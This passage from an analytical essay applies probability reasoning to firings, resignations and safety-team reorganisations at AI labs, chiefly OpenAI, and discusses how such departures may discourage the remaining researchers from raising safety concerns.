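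If Achiam was right, even a lab that tolerates dissent would fire someone for a leak, so such firings are weak evidence of its attitude to criticism. His claim is most plausible for general warnings, which employees of several labs do make openly. Thezvi doubted that there was only one red line, because current OpenAI staff did not talk in public as though they were free to say anything else. Achiam was better placed to know but, as an employee, had reason to describe his company favourably. A list of OpenAI staff who had publicly criticised a particular company decision, and what happened to them afterwards, would be better evidence than either man's impression.

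### Do patterns tell outsiders more than single departures?

Tech Brew (2026) argued in February that turnover at big technology companies is normal, but that many prominent exits in a short time "point to a bigger ethical problem". The example supports the general idea, because one firing and one unrelated protest resignation at the same lab would each multiply the odds by 3 and together raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

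The exits have to be unrelated, though, and news reports can make them look more numerous or closer together than they were. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* listed Zoë Hitzig's resignation over advertising, Ryan Beiermeister's firing, and an engineer's post about the threat from AI. But OpenAI had fired Beiermeister a month before the press found out, and the engineer's post was a warning, not a departure. The article therefore covered two departures, about a month apart, over different products.

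When The Next Web reported that OpenAI's safety head, Heidecke, was leaving, it also described earlier changes to the company's safety teams. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. Its AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave Achiam, who led it, the title of "chief futurist". These are more fairly counted as three events than as seven warning signs (four people and three teams), because a leader's exit and the end of the leader's team are closely connected. Three reorganisations of safety work in under two years are evidence that OpenAI had trouble sustaining such teams, but weaker evidence that it punished dissent, since companies also reorganise for other reasons.

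A firing may cause later resignations. Thezvi thought it "highly plausible" that Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 contributed to the departures of Leike and Sutskever the next month. Leike himself cited priorities and computing power, so this is speculation. If it is right, an outsider who counted the firing and the resignations separately would count some evidence twice.

A pattern of departures across several companies is harder to use as evidence against any one of them. Tech Brew's article also covered departures from xAI, where the co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted friendly farewells while Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. If researchers are leaving every lab more often, the cause may be the state of the technology or the number of job offers, and the likelihood ratio between a punishing lab and a tolerant one could stay the same.

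People who look for patterns also need to count the researchers who kept their jobs. Suppose Dana's lab has 100 safety researchers and she is the only one it fires all year. A lab of that size that punishes dissent fires three a year on average, and would fire exactly one in only about 15% of years, compared with about 37% for a tolerant lab. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.4, and the chance that Dana's lab punishes dissent falls from 20% to 9%.

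The earlier figure of 43% was right for someone who knew only about Dana. The other 99 researchers are further evidence in the lab's favor. Newspapers report firings but rarely mention how many people the company could have fired and didn't. Patterns therefore do matter more than single departures, as long as they include uneventful years.

### The effect on people who stay

A firing can silence colleagues whatever the true reason for it, because they have to guess the reason. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 in 100 safety researchers raise a serious concern each year, and a lab that punishes dissent fires 2 of those 20. A colleague who thinks there is a 20% chance that her lab punishes dissent would put her risk of being fired over a memo at 2%. After Dana's firing, she would raise the first estimate to 43% and the second to about 4%, even if the managers cared only about the laptop.

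A doubled risk might well stop someone from mentioning an odd test result that could turn out to be nothing, especially if she has a mortgage and unvested equity. It probably wouldn't stop her from reporting that a model was about to help build a weapon. Labs would then first lose the early, uncertain warnings, which come when a problem might still be easy to fix.

Colleagues may also read meaning into who was fired. Huo reported that, according to the three researchers' letter, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI employees who signed the July open letter on pacing could see her dismissal as a warning to them, although she says the company gave the executive's email as the reason. Wang also wrote that she was hearing of "vague rumors" inside OpenAI meant to discredit the three. Her account of the rumours is secondhand, but rumours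 could easily frighten people more than a stated reason would, because nobody can tell which rule to avoid breaking.

OpenAI seems to have tried to reassure its staff with a memo denying that it fires people for raising concerns. It told NPR that the memo went out on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the three posted their letter. Like the denial in the example, the memo can't have done much to persuade anyone who already doubted the company.

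Fear also makes it harder to find out what employees think. In November 2023 most OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner didn't sign and later described pressure to sign. Thezvi argued that if staff saw colleagues frozen out for refusing, many would have signed to protect themselves, and the reported 95% support would mean little.

Four of the 13 people who signed the "right to warn" letter were then working at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, used his name. Thezvi took this as a sign that OpenAI was not doing well on open criticism. This evidence is modest because Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, so he had less to fear. The letter also appeared soon after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, so the four may have been reacting to the agreements rather than to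 the April firings.

As fewer researchers dare to raise concerns, a lab's firing rate reveals less about whether it punishes dissent. If only 5 in 100 researchers at a punishing lab raised concerns, and the lab fired one in ten of them, it would fire 0.5 in 100 for dissent and 1 in 100 for misconduct. One more firing would raise an outsider's estimate that the lab punishes dissent from 20% to only 27%. A lab that frightened everyone into silence would have no dissenters to fire, so its record would look the same as a tolerant lab's.

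No published study appears to have measured whether OpenAI's employees became quieter after October 2026. A lab could investigate by comparing how many concerns employees signed and how many they raised anonymously, before and after a firing. If signed concerns fell while anonymous ones rose, fear would be the most likely explanation. If both fell, employees might have had less to worry about or stopped trusting the anonymous channel too.
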